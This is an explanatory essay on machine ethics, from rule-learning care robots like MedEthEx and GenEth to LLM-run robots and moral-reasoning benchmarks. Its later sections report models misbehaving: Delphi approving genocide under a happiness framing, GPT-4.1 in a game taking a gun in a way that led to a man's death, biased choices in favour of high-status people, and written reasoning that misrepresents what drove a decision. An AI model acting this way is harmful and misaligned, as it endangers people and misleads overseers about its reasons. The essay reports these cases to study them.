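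This single point also decides the outcome in seven of the nine combinations of harm and benefit on the Andersons' scale. The rule accepts a fully autonomous refusal in all nine, even when the patient will die, but it challenges the refusal in those seven if someone has entered a lower autonomy rating.

MedEthEx cannot work out that number. Anderson and colleagues say that a fully autonomous decision must rest on sufficient understanding and be sufficiently free of external constraints, such as pressure from relatives, and internal ones, such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational fears. Someone has to judge how much is sufficient. If Ada refuses the tablet because it makes her dizzy, one doctor might score the dizziness as an effect of medication that is interfering with her decision, while another might consider it an excellent reason to refuse. The team made the same kind of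 judgement in the training cases when they counted the religious patient's belief as part of an autonomous choice, and the resignation of the man with the growth as a symptom.

MedEthEx includes questions to help the user with the scoring. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* describes a later system that applies similar medical principles but takes in plainer facts about the patient and links them to the principles through a causal network. The doctor has less scoring to do, but the designers have to decide which facts bear on autonomy and how strongly.

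The Andersons' robot EthEl avoids the difficulty by assuming that the patient is competent. According to *Robot Be Good* in Scientific American, an overseer, typically a doctor, tells the robot when the medicine is due, how much harm missing it could cause, how much good taking it could do, and how quickly the harm would occur and the good be lost. The robot updates its scores as time passes. It reminds the patient once the learned rule favours doing so, and e-mails the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

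EthEl's rule differs from the one MedEthEx learned. EthEl should challenge the patient whenever not doing so would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote her welfare, and its rule omits the condition about full autonomy. If Ada is perfectly lucid and the tablet matters, MedEthEx would advise a health worker to accept her decision, while EthEl would remind her again and eventually write to her doctor. The difference is defensible for a reminder, which is a small imposition. An e-mail about a refusal she wanted kept quiet is a larger one. EthEl counts reporting her too soon as a violation of her autonomy, but it has no separate duty to keep a confidence.

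### How a clash of verdicts exposes a missing consideration

Unlike the programs in the previous section, the Andersons' later system, GenEth, can sometimes detect that its designer has left something out, at least during training. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents it as a general tool for ethicists. The system starts without a list of duties. The ethicist enters a case, names its morally relevant features, and marks the better action. The system starts from a rule that approves everything and tightens it until it excludes every wrong answer. If that would also exclude a right answer, the system adds an alternative condition.

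Suppose an ethicist gives two cases identical scores but decides that a robot should tell the family about a refused tablet in only one of them. GenEth detects a contradiction. If both verdicts are correct, the cases must differ in a feature the ethicist has not mentioned, or in the degree of a feature she has mentioned. Perhaps only one of the patients asked for secrecy. The ethicist adds that feature so the rule can take it into account.

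This improves on a fixed list of values, but it depends on someone happening to enter two cases that conflict. Once the robot is working in Ada's kitchen, no ethicist is there to contradict it, so it won't learn anything the training cases left out.

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's rules by asking five ethicists 28 questions about reminding patients to take medicine, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists gave the same answer as the system 123 times out of 140, or 88%. On every question, most of them agreed with the system's answer.

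The figure somewhat overstates GenEth's success, because about 60% of the questions came from cases it had trained on, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with it every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. They disagreed most about whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, which is the dilemma MedEthEx began with and the closest of the four subjects to Ada's. The Andersons reply that an autonomous machine is unlikely to work on such a sensitive question.

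They also expect people to agree more readily about how machines should treat us than about how we should treat one another, a claim they repeat in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018). Some evidence on this empirical claim comes from a project that collected the public's views.

### May a robot lie for someone's own good?

Ronald Arkin, the designer of the governor for armed robots, worked with Alan Wagner of Penn State, Jason Borenstein of Georgia Tech and others to study robots that deceive people for those people's benefit. They wanted a robot whose decisions would approximate what an average adult, or an ethics expert, would recommend. One scenario concerns whether a teacher may offer false encouragement to an older adult who is learning to sort pills into an organiser and doing it badly, so that the learner doesn't give up. The other concerns whether an adult playing the board game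 Connect Four with a child may lose on purpose or let the child cheat.

In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) put these questions to 100 lay people and 22 ethics experts. The lay people said what they thought was right, while the experts applied formal frameworks such as utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and the ethics of care. Most lay people were wary of deceiving an older adult who was sorting pills badly, and most of the frameworks also gave reasons for caution. This overlap is useful, but it doesn't show that the public and the experts agree, because an expert who works out what Kant's theory implies may not believe the theory.

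Those surveys described people deceiving people. *From HHI to HRI* (Borenstein, Melo Cruz and colleagues, 2023) calls it largely an open question whether such findings carry over to robots. *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* (Melo Cruz, Chen and colleagues) reports three further surveys on this question, all from early 2023. In these, 86 Americans judged a human deceiver, 82 judged a robot described in words, and 78 judged a robot that most of the scenarios also showed on video. The researchers added a game with an older adult and a scenario in which a swimming teacher falsely promises to catch a child who jumps into deep water. The table gives the share of answers that accepted deception.

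| Who is deceived | By a human | By a robot (text) | By a robot (video) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older adult sorting pills | 24% | 14% | 23% |
| Child learning to swim | 29% | 18% | 33% (text only) |
| Older adult playing Connect Four | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Child playing Connect Four | 71% | 51% | 51% |

Most answers opposed deception about pills and swimming, whoever the deceiver was. People who ruled it out for pills mostly explained that a mistake could injure or kill someone. For the game, answers about robots were split almost evenly, and only the 60% figure differed clearly from chance. These are percentages of answers, and each person gave several (82 people gave 573 answers about the pills), so a test that treats every answer as independent will overstate the certainty of the results.

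The surveys do not establish which features of a case affected people's answers. Melo Cruz and colleagues chose the scenarios to contrast high and low risk, but concede that they differ in other ways, including the use of the word "game". The researchers expected the learner's frustration to matter and asked separately about calm and frustrated learners, but no respondent mentioned frustration in the written explanations of the pill-sorting answers. A robot could reproduce the percentages without representing the considerations that produced them.

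The table also counts somewhat against the Andersons' optimism. In the Connect Four game with a child, people agreed less about what a robot should do than about what a human should do. With the pills, they agreed more about the robot in the written version and about equally in the version with video. The participants were members of the public rather than ethicists, and they judged only two kinds of task, so the Andersons' claim may still be true for ethicists or for other tasks. But the results don't justify assuming that people will disagree less about moral questions because the agent is a machine.

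The researchers have doubts of their own. *A Robot Ethics Dilemma* admits that its test for an expert, whether someone is a philosophy professor who teaches ethics, is imperfect, and that such experts disagree profoundly. It also points out that some people may prefer comfort to honesty, so a strictly honest robot might not treat them as they wish. Borenstein, Arkin and Wagner go further in *A Metaethical Reflection*. They think it may be justifiable to program robots to follow laws and professional codes, but they see too many unsolved problems, technical and otherwise, to release a robot that tries to reason morally like a human. They worry, among other things, that more advanced reasoning may make the robot less predictable. Their doubts deserve some weight because they had spent years building such a robot.

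### Learning from crowds

A few hundred survey answers are a small sample of human morality, and two well-known projects collected far more. The Moral Machine was a website that showed visitors a self-driving car about to crash and asked which of two groups it should kill. According to Melo Cruz and colleagues, it collected more than 40 million decisions from millions of people in 233 countries and territories. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, reported that the strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Countries fell into three broad clusters, and the preference for the young was much weaker in the cluster that included many Asian countries.

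The numbers were enormous, but the visitors had chosen to take part, and many were young, educated men. The form of the question also mattered, because visitors had to choose one group or the other. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) also let people say that the car should treat the two groups equally, most did so for characteristics such as age, which millions more answers to the original question could not have revealed.

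In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues used the choices of 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website to model each person's preferences, then had the models vote on new crashes. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had ruled out distinctions by age or sex in unavoidable accidents, so a car that followed the vote would have broken the commission's rule.

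In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model trained on about 1.7 million judgements of short descriptions of everyday life, such as helping a friend or ignoring a phone call. Many of the judgements came from paid workers in the United States. Human raters accepted around 92% of Delphi's answers to test questions, a far higher share than for the general language models of the time.

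After the researchers put Delphi online, members of the public soon found questions that it answered terribly. For example, it answered that genocide was acceptable if it would make everybody happy. Phrases about making people happy usually accompany kind acts, so a program that relies on statistical patterns can easily get such questions wrong. The 92% figure applied to questions like those in the training data, and people trying to catch Delphi out asked different ones. Its makers stressed that it described people's judgements and should not be used for advice. Critics, including Zeerak Talat and colleagues (2022), replied that a system which answers "it's wrong" looks like an authority on morality whatever its makers intend.

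Both projects learned from far more judgements than the Andersons' did, but their results were harder to inspect. Nobody could read Delphi's rule for lying to a patient, or trace it to four cases and dispute one of them.

### Does agreement make a judgement right?

Even a perfect record of what people judge to be right would not show whether those judgements are correct. *A Robot Ethics Dilemma* calls overlooking this the fallacy of common practice, and gives speeding as an example. Most drivers may speed and see nothing wrong with it, but that doesn't make it ethical. A robot trained on majority opinion would learn the majority's errors and apply them more consistently than people do.

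Consulting experts reduces this problem but does not remove it. Anderson and colleagues note that medicine has only recently moved away from a paternalistic model, in which the doctor decided and the patient complied. If someone had trained MedEthEx on the consensus of that period, it might well have learned to override the religious patient, and it would have fitted its training cases just as perfectly.

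The Andersons' answer comes from John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium. One starts with cases on which careful people agree, finds a principle that accounts for them, tests it on further cases, and, where the principle and a judgement conflict, revises whichever seems less secure. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks moral judgements are no evidence at all, because philosophers also test their theories against judgements about cases. The Andersons themselves rejected Bentham's theory because of what it implied about killing one person to save five. Without such judgements, it is hard to see what a robot or its programmers could learn ethics from.

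But Rawls's method involves revising judgements to fit principles as well as principles to fit judgements, and the program does only the second. A person who finds an attractive principle may realise that her verdict on a case was a prejudice. MedEthEx has to fit every verdict it receives. GenEth can expose a contradiction between two verdicts, but only the ethicist can decide that one of them was mistaken, and GenEth can't expose a prejudice that she applies consistently, because it never produces a contradiction.

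Agreed cases may also fail to settle disputed ones, because many different rules fit the same agreed cases but give different answers elsewhere. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of dividing up the possible cases would have fitted their verdicts, and that their algorithm tends to select rules that constrain as few duties as possible. This tendency is sensible in a learning algorithm, but it is not a moral reason, and it could decide between two answers in a disputed case. Agreed cases can therefore rule out bad principles, but they may leave several decent ones.

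The two teams draw opposite conclusions about what a robot should do when people cannot agree. *A Robot Ethics Dilemma* suggests that the robot might do something that at least some of them would consider reasonable, preferably when little is at stake. That seems fine for a board game. The Andersons hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree, and in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) they recommend keeping a human involved in such cases. This policy is more cautious, but Ada's request shows a problem with it. To hand her case to a person, the robot has to tell that person about the tablet. Her doctor would be a better choice than her daughter, but somebody has to choose before she refuses.

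## Do robots run by large language models reason about ethics?

MedEthEx and the consequence engine could consider only what somebody had listed in advance. A large language model is a neural network that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, and it needs no such list. If Ada mentions that her tablet makes her dizzy, a robot run by such a model can take that into account, and if she gives no reason, the robot can ask for one. The drawback is that nobody can read the model's rule for weighing her reasons, whereas a doctor could read the rule MedEthEx used.

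### From camera images to a decision

*Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning* (Abbo, Lenaerts and Belpaeme, 2026) describes a small wheeled robot that acted as a vacuum cleaner in a living room. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that accepts images as well as text, chose its actions. The robot turns on the spot and takes ten pictures covering 180 degrees, and the model lists the people, pets and activities in them. The model then receives this list and the pictures, with plain English instructions that describe its role as a "value-aware vacuum cleaner", state the time, and explain that the robot can observe, clean or return to its dock. The model writes out its reasoning step by step, the software feeds that text back to the model for a final decision, and conventional code drives the wheels.

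Abbo and colleagues tested the robot in three situations. When someone on the sofa was watching television, the robot put off cleaning because of the noise. When the person was looking at a phone, it started cleaning, on the grounds that using a phone doesn't require silence. When a dog was moving about nearby, it waited because the dog might be hurt or frightened. Nobody had written a rule about dogs or television. But the researchers report no scores, and a robot that often decides badly could still make three sensible decisions. They also chose not to use models that reason at greater length, because they are slower.

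More ambitious systems often split the work between two models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) describes one that takes in text, images, video and audio and produces text, which can include a plan. A vision-language-action model turns images and instructions into movements. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes a version that runs on the robot, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced a more capable one in November. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the company applies safety measures at several levels, from avoiding collisions to reasoning about whether an action is safe before taking it. Ada's request would come up at the level of text, since the robot has to decide whether to send a message and hardly needs to move.

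### Where the moral guidance comes from

Much of what a language model learns about ethics comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict ordinary text. People write a great deal about cruelty, loyalty and unfairness, and a model that predicts their writing well has to pick up something about these subjects. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for this knowledge inside 14 models. To find a direction in a model's internal space that stands for care, for example, they recorded its internal activity as it read short scenarios about care and subtracted its average activity for other kinds of moral concern. Reddit posts that people had labelled as being about care tended to lie further along this direction than other posts.

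These directions already existed in models that had only been pretrained, and later training rearranged some of them. When the researchers added a direction to a model's activity while it was answering, its moral judgements shifted in the expected way. This is good evidence that models do more than repeat moral phrases, though a model could have the concept of care and still apply it badly.

Developers then have people compare pairs of answers, and train the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. Like MedEthEx, the model learns from people's judgments, but it learns from far more of them and doesn't produce a rule that people can read.

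Written documents are the third source. When an interviewer asked roboticists in 2009 about Asimov's laws, they replied that the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind quote this answer in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) and point out that this is no longer a problem, because a developer can now paste the laws, or any other rules, in front of every request to the model. They call a document containing such rules a robot constitution.

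The researchers generated their rules from photographs of homes and offices. A model suggests a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator makes the change. The model then writes instructions that would be good or bad in the new scene, and rules to prevent the bad ones. Software merges the rules, leaving out any that repeat or conflict with earlier ones. Finally, the model invents a case in which a rule gives the wrong result, amends the rule to cover it, and repeats the process. For example, a robot that may never injure a human might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, so the amended version of Asimov's first law refers to minimising harm.

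The team tested the constitutions on ASIMOV, a collection of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable, and compared the answers with human judgements. Amending one generated constitution raised its agreement with people from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best constitution reached 84.3%, higher than human-written constitutions or no constitution. But many of the questions are easy for people, such as whether a robot chef should leave the kitchen with the stove on. One of the dilemmas is whether to take over the world economy to make paper clips.

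Ada's case is harder. One of the generated constitutions includes rules to respect people's privacy, to report concerns to the appropriate personnel, and to always put human safety and well-being first. The merging step should have left out conflicting rules, but these three conflict only when someone like Ada refuses a tablet. The third seems to favour telling her daughter, unless being able to trust the robot is part of Ada's well-being. The constitution doesn't settle that, so the model has to decide. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that short, general constitutions depend more on the model's good sense. Longer ones held up better when the researchers instructed a model to treat good as bad.

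### From rules to reasons

A carer who knows only that she must report refusals can't tell whether the rule covers a vitamin pill, but she can work it out if she knows what the rule is for. For much the same reason, developers of general language models have been moving towards explaining the guidance they give their models. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which it uses to train its Claude models. The constitution replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI reasoned that more capable models need judgement in situations their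 instructions don't cover.

It is not yet clear how well this kind of training carries over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) describes training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although the training had concerned other people's choices. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved scores on the test, but not in separate audits. This seems to favour teaching reasons. However, Jack Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both can be right, because a method that carries over to one new test may still fail on another.

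An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, tried something similar with a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. They took 680 scenarios on which human annotators had disagreed and had Claude Sonnet 4 reason through each one as a utilitarian, a duty-based theorist and a virtue ethicist. They then rewarded the small model for reaching one theory's verdict and for reasoning in that theory's way. On scenarios it had not seen, its alignment score rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for duty-based ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rise of 0.757 doesn't mean that three-quarters of the verdicts changed, because the formula that calculates each theory's share must be set to magnify differences between the theories to produce a rise that large. The "utilitarian" answers are also only the ones Claude gave when reasoning as a utilitarian. Still, the result shows that a developer can teach a model a style of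 moral reasoning that it then applies to new cases of the same general type.

### Marking moral reasoning against a checklist

People tend to rate language models' moral judgements highly. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified moral Turing test* (Aharoni et al., 2024), 299 American adults read pairs of moral evaluations, one by a person and one by GPT-4, without being told that a computer had written any of them. They rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025), participants rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, thoughtful and correct than advice from the *New York Times*'s ethics column. But both studies measured only how expert the answers seemed to readers.

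For *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 53 people with a background in moral philosophy wrote checklists for grading reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. Each checklist has at least 20 criteria, such as naming a person the decision affects or explaining how two considerations bear on each other, and each criterion is weighted by importance. The criteria don't require a particular verdict, and when experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions about the same 30 cases, both sets scored about equally.

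Another language model then graded the reasoning of 14 models against half of the checklists. The 14 models met between 72.0% and 85.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but only between 26.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 65.1% (a large Qwen3 model) of those for integrating conflicting considerations logically. Skill at mathematics or coding did not predict a model's score.

There are two reasons to treat these scores with caution. First, Chiu and colleagues marked the "thinking" a model writes before its answer, and for commercial models they often had only a summary of it. Second, the experts' own good arguments, of about 500 words each, averaged only 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. A careful philosopher who follows one line of argument will leave out many points that another has put on the checklist.

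Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, emphasize this second problem. The philosophers had written a checklist of everything a good analysis might mention, whereas the models had written an ordinary answer. Zhu and Lazar had the models write checklists too. The table gives the weighted percentage of the human checklist that each model covered in 100 cases, first with its own checklist and then with an ordinary answer.

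| Model | Own checklist | Ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The difference between the columns shows that a model may be able to identify a consideration and still leave it out of its answer. This is a strong objection to using the original scores to measure what models can identify, but weaker evidence about their reasoning as a whole. A model with three billion parameters, tiny by current standards, scored within three points of Gemini 2.5 Pro at writing checklists but more than 17 points below it in ordinary answers. Listing considerations seems to be the easy part. Almost any model could list privacy, health and trust as considerations in Ada's case, but her robot would still have to decide which matters most.

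Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were more specific than their instructions allowed. GPT-5.4 proposed more general versions, Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, and together they changed 44% of the criteria. The average score of 13 models' ordinary answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Part of this rise is a fair correction, because some of the original criteria combined several demands. But looser criteria are easier to meet, and language models chose which ones to loosen. On the revised test, a small model, Gemma 3 4B, scored 89.0, slightly more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the test now barely distinguishes strong models from weak ones.

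Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model reasons about ethics. Haas and colleagues (2026) explain why in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, coauthored by Joshua May, who drew the earlier distinction between moral performance and moral competence. They argue that a model may produce a facsimile of moral reasoning, because it has learned from many examples what such reasoning looks like. Good outputs alone can't show whether the reasoning is genuine. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results don't settle this, and that a model could write excellent checklists but fail in messier settings where it has to notice for itself what matters.

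### Tests closer to what a robot does

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can work out from video what someone should do next. It used 1,853 questions about 1,077 clips filmed from the point of view of the person acting, and each question offered five possible actions and five justifications. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the norm of helping conflicts with the norm of staying safe. The best answer is to get onto dry ground first. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the models, choosing both the right action and the right justification 53.7% of the time, compared with 39.8% for GPT-4o and 92.4% for people.

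The researchers then examined the models' reasoning on 100 questions and attributed more than 70% of the errors to misjudging which norms applied or which mattered more, and less than 25% to misreading the scene. These errors are more worrying than failures on dilemmas, because people largely agree about these cases. The models date from 2024 and 2025, though, and the gap has probably narrowed since.

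A robot also has to respect the limits of its own body, such as how much force it may use. These limits concern safety more than ethics, but a robot that correctly decides to help Ada out of her chair can still hurt her by using too much force. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) extended the ASIMOV questions to video and to these limits, and found a gap between how models handle text and how they handle other inputs. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, every leading model in that test broke the limits at least 30% of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1.

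*ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) put 12 models in the role of the player in *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game whose player controls androids. The researchers recorded every path through six of the game's chapters. Each model received the screenshots and dialogue, kept its own notes, and chose what the android would do, with no moral rules to follow.

In one scene of the game, an android can obtain information that would help protect humans, but only by shooting another android. Li and colleagues also described this choice to the models in a short text. GPT-4.1 mini always chose to shoot in the text version and never in the game. OpenAI's o3 chose to shoot 87.3% of the time in the text version and never in the game. The difference between the two versions was statistically significant for nine of the 12 models, at a fairly lenient threshold. Adding the game's dialogue to the text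 lowered o3's figure to 64.2%, adding images lowered it to 40.2%, and adding both lowered it to 17.5%.

The difference between o3's responses to the text and the game may not be a fault. People can also approve of a killing in a one-line summary and balk when they see the victim, and the game may include morally relevant details that the text leaves out. The game may also simply resemble stories in which the sympathetic character refuses to shoot. The scoring doesn't help decide between these explanations, because Li and colleagues count sparing the android as a failure to protect humans. But a developer who had tested o3 only on the text would have expected nearly the opposite of what it did in the game.

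In another scene, similar to Ada's case but violent, a household android has orders to stay still while its owner endangers a child. GPT-4o mini protected the child in only 9.7% of runs, while GLM-4.5V and GPT-4.1 always did. GPT-4.1 also took the owner's gun, and its later choices led to his death. More reasoning did not reliably help, as Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored lower on both obedience and preventing harm when it reasoned at length before choosing.

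Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, studied the more ordinary decision of which of two people or groups a robot should help first. They wrote nine scenarios set in care, education and public services, each pitting many people against few, young against old, or high status against low. GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite answered as robots in the United States, China, Japan and Mexico, in the local language and with four styles of prompt. Repeating each combination 100 times produced 57,600 decisions, all in text.

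The researchers compared the answers with results from the Moral Machine, the online survey about car crashes. If Americans favoured the larger group more strongly than the Japanese did, for instance, a robot in the United States should do so more often than one in Japan. The models scored 0.086 on a scale where 1 means that they always ranked the countries in the same order as the survey and 0 means no relation. Mistral Large did best, at 0.315. Asking the models to reason step by step sometimes worsened the match, while describing local tendencies in the prompt improved it more consistently.

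Preferences about whom a car should kill are a doubtful guide to whom a robot should help, as Ng and Kasneci partly concede. But one of their findings doesn't depend on the comparison. When a chief executive and a homeless patient both needed a rehabilitation session, GPT-4o chose the homeless patient every time in 9 of the 16 combinations of country and prompt. When a celebrity and an ordinary traveller both needed a new ticket, it chose the celebrity every time in 14 of 16. One could argue that the homeless patient has fewer alternatives, but it is hard to think of a good reason to favour the celebrity. The order of the options can't explain both results, because the higher-status person always came first.

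### Do the stated reasons produce the verdict?

A robot that runs on a language model can always give a reason for what it did, but it is much harder to find out whether that reason influenced the decision.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to universal ethical principles. The models responded to six dilemmas, including whether a doctor should tell the truth, and other language models assigned the answers to stages. Of more than 600 answers, 86% fell into the top two stages. Roughly 20% of human adults reason at those stages, and about half reason at the fourth, which is about following society's rules. The models' stage hardly varied from one dilemma to another. Kasat and colleagues suspect "moral ventriloquism", meaning that the models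 have learned to sound like mature moral reasoners without reasoning that way.

The researchers also checked whether the models' reasons matched their choices. Overall, they matched fairly well, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, such as GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave high-minded reasons for choices that the researchers classed as typical of a lower stage. The mismatch was smallest in large models trained specifically to reason, such as DeepSeek R1.

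The charge of ventriloquism goes further than this evidence supports. A professor of ethics would probably also score near the top on all six dilemmas, and nobody would conclude that she was faking. Kohlberg assigned stages by a person's reasons, not their choice, so two people at the same stage can disagree about whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife. This makes it hard to say what a low-stage choice is. Kasat and colleagues admit that the highest stages resemble what feedback training rewards, and that they can't tell from their evidence what causes a model's answers.

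A close match between a model's reasons and its choices would not prove much either, because the model might generate the choice first and then reasons to fit it. In Sermanet and colleagues' example, Gemini 1.5 Pro's answer begins with the verdict that leaving the stove on violates the constitution, and the explanation follows. A language model generates its answer in order, so the explanation cannot have influenced the verdict.

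The reasons a model gives before its verdict can also mislead. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, including when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that did not mention the pattern.

The best way to test whether a model decides by reasoning is to change the reasons and see whether the decision changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by inserting mistakes into models' written reasoning. On some tasks the final answer usually changed, and on others it hardly ever did. The steering experiments by Yu and colleagues changed the model's internal activity instead of its written reasoning. They show that moral concepts inside a model can affect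 its judgements, but not that its written reasons do.

Abbo and colleagues' vacuum cleaner would be easy to test this way because its software already feeds the written reasoning back to the model before the final decision. An experimenter could delete the sentence about frightening the dog and see whether the robot starts to clean. With Ada's robot, the experimenter could change "Ada is lucid" to "Ada is confused". If the robot still kept the secret and still told the doctor it was respecting a lucid patient's wishes, the doctor would have good reason not to believe that explanation.

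## Can morality be captured by any algorithm at all?

Some philosophers think morality does not come in a form that anyone could program. If they are right, an engineer whose robot handles Ada badly will find the same fault in the next version. Computer scientists have also proved mathematically that certain moral tasks are impossible for any algorithm, or for any algorithm that finishes in a reasonable time.

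### The case against a moral rulebook

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, object to weapons that choose their own targets, but one of their two objections would apply equally to a care robot. (The other, about acting for the right reasons, belongs to the next section.) In outline, it runs:

1. A programmed robot can track what morality requires only if its programmers give it principles that cover the cases it meets.
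2. No set of principles fully captures what morality requires.
3. Therefore, no programmed robot can track what morality requires.

Purves and colleagues treat the first premise as fairly obvious. They cite the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that explicit instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions. They admit that either premise could be false. But if both are true, they apply to every future machine, unlike objections about the quality of today's sensors.

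The second premise is that codifiability, the thesis that general principles can state moral knowledge completely, is false. The best-known critic of codifiability, the philosopher John McDowell, argues in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that however carefully people write down their moral outlook, cases will turn up in which applying the rules mechanically seems wrong to them. The rules never contained everything they thought, so this can happen even if they haven't changed their minds.

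Suppose Ada's clinic starts with the rule that the robot reports every refused tablet. Someone adds an exception for vitamins, and another for residents who have already told their families. Then a resident refuses a sedative that her daughter has been pressing on her to keep her quiet. A good nurse would see at once that this case is different, even if she had never thought of one like it.

McDowell compares this ability to perception. Someone who misses a party to comfort a friend has noticed many facts, including that the party would be fun, but sees the friend's distress as the one that matters. He argues that a fixed ranking of concerns could not replace this ability, because nobody can rank concerns in advance for every predicament life may bring.

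Jonathan Dancy's particularism is more radical. He holds that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to him, but not if you discover that he stole it from the library. Similarly, the fact that the news would reassure Ada's daughter is usually a reason to tell her, but not if it would reassure her because she wants evidence that her mother can no longer manage her own money.

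Dancy's view directly challenges the Andersons' programs, which learn how much each duty matters but treat preventing harm, for example, as always counting in an action's favour. If Dancy is right, adjusting the weights will not be enough, because the same duty can sometimes count against an action.

### Defending the principles

Defenders of principles attack the second premise. They can reply that Dancy's examples describe the reasons carelessly. The real principle, they can say, is to return things to their rightful owners, and it gives the same answer before and after you learn about the theft. W. D. Ross's duties also survive many apparent exceptions, since a promise can still count for something when a stronger duty outweighs it.

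Frank Jackson, who devised the case of Jill and the three drugs, made a more general reply with Philip Pettit and Michael Smith in 2000. People learn words such as "cruel" from a limited number of examples and then largely agree on how to apply them to new cases. The three philosophers argued that this would be impossible if cruel acts had no pattern in common, and that any such pattern could in theory be stated as a principle.

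McDowell had anticipated something like this. A child sees what to do in a few cases, hears some talk about why, and then copes with new cases. McDowell thinks that guessing a universal formula from so little evidence would be no less mysterious than coping without one. In his view, the child needs only to share with other people a nature and a way of life that lead them to find the same things similar.

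Jackson, Pettit and Smith seem right that there must be some pattern, but it might be far too long for anyone to write down. A short principle is easy to write down but hard to apply. "Treat people with respect" may have no exceptions, but a robot that stores the sentence still has to work out whether reminding Ada a third time is disrespectful. Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, contrasts such rules with a computer command like "If the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape right", which leaves nothing to interpret. He thinks it is an open empirical question whether machines can be made to follow abstract rules.

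Purves and colleagues point out that many philosophers who believe in moral principles accept that people need judgement to apply them. A defender could therefore refute the second premise without solving the programmer's problem. Purves and colleagues could save their argument by changing "principles" to "principles that a machine can apply without judgement".

### Networks that need no stated principles

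The other reply is to dispute the first premise. The programmers of a neural network write a procedure for learning from examples and don't have to state any moral principles. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang 2021) reports that Delphi, the model trained on everyday moral judgements, learned to distinguish helping a friend, which is generally good, from helping a friend spread fake news. Nobody had to write that exception. This way of learning should appeal to particularists, because the network can treat the same feature differently depending on which other features are present.

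If a trained network judged well, morality would in one sense have been codified, because the network is a finite list of numbers and instructions. McDowell argues against a different kind of codification, in universal formulas that could serve as premises in a person's reasoning. He does not show that no physical mechanism could respond to cases as a good person does, and a good person's brain may be such a mechanism. The argument works only if "principles" means the same thing in both premises. If it means general moral statements, trained networks are a counterexample to the first premise, and if it covers any finite set of instructions, nobody has established the second.

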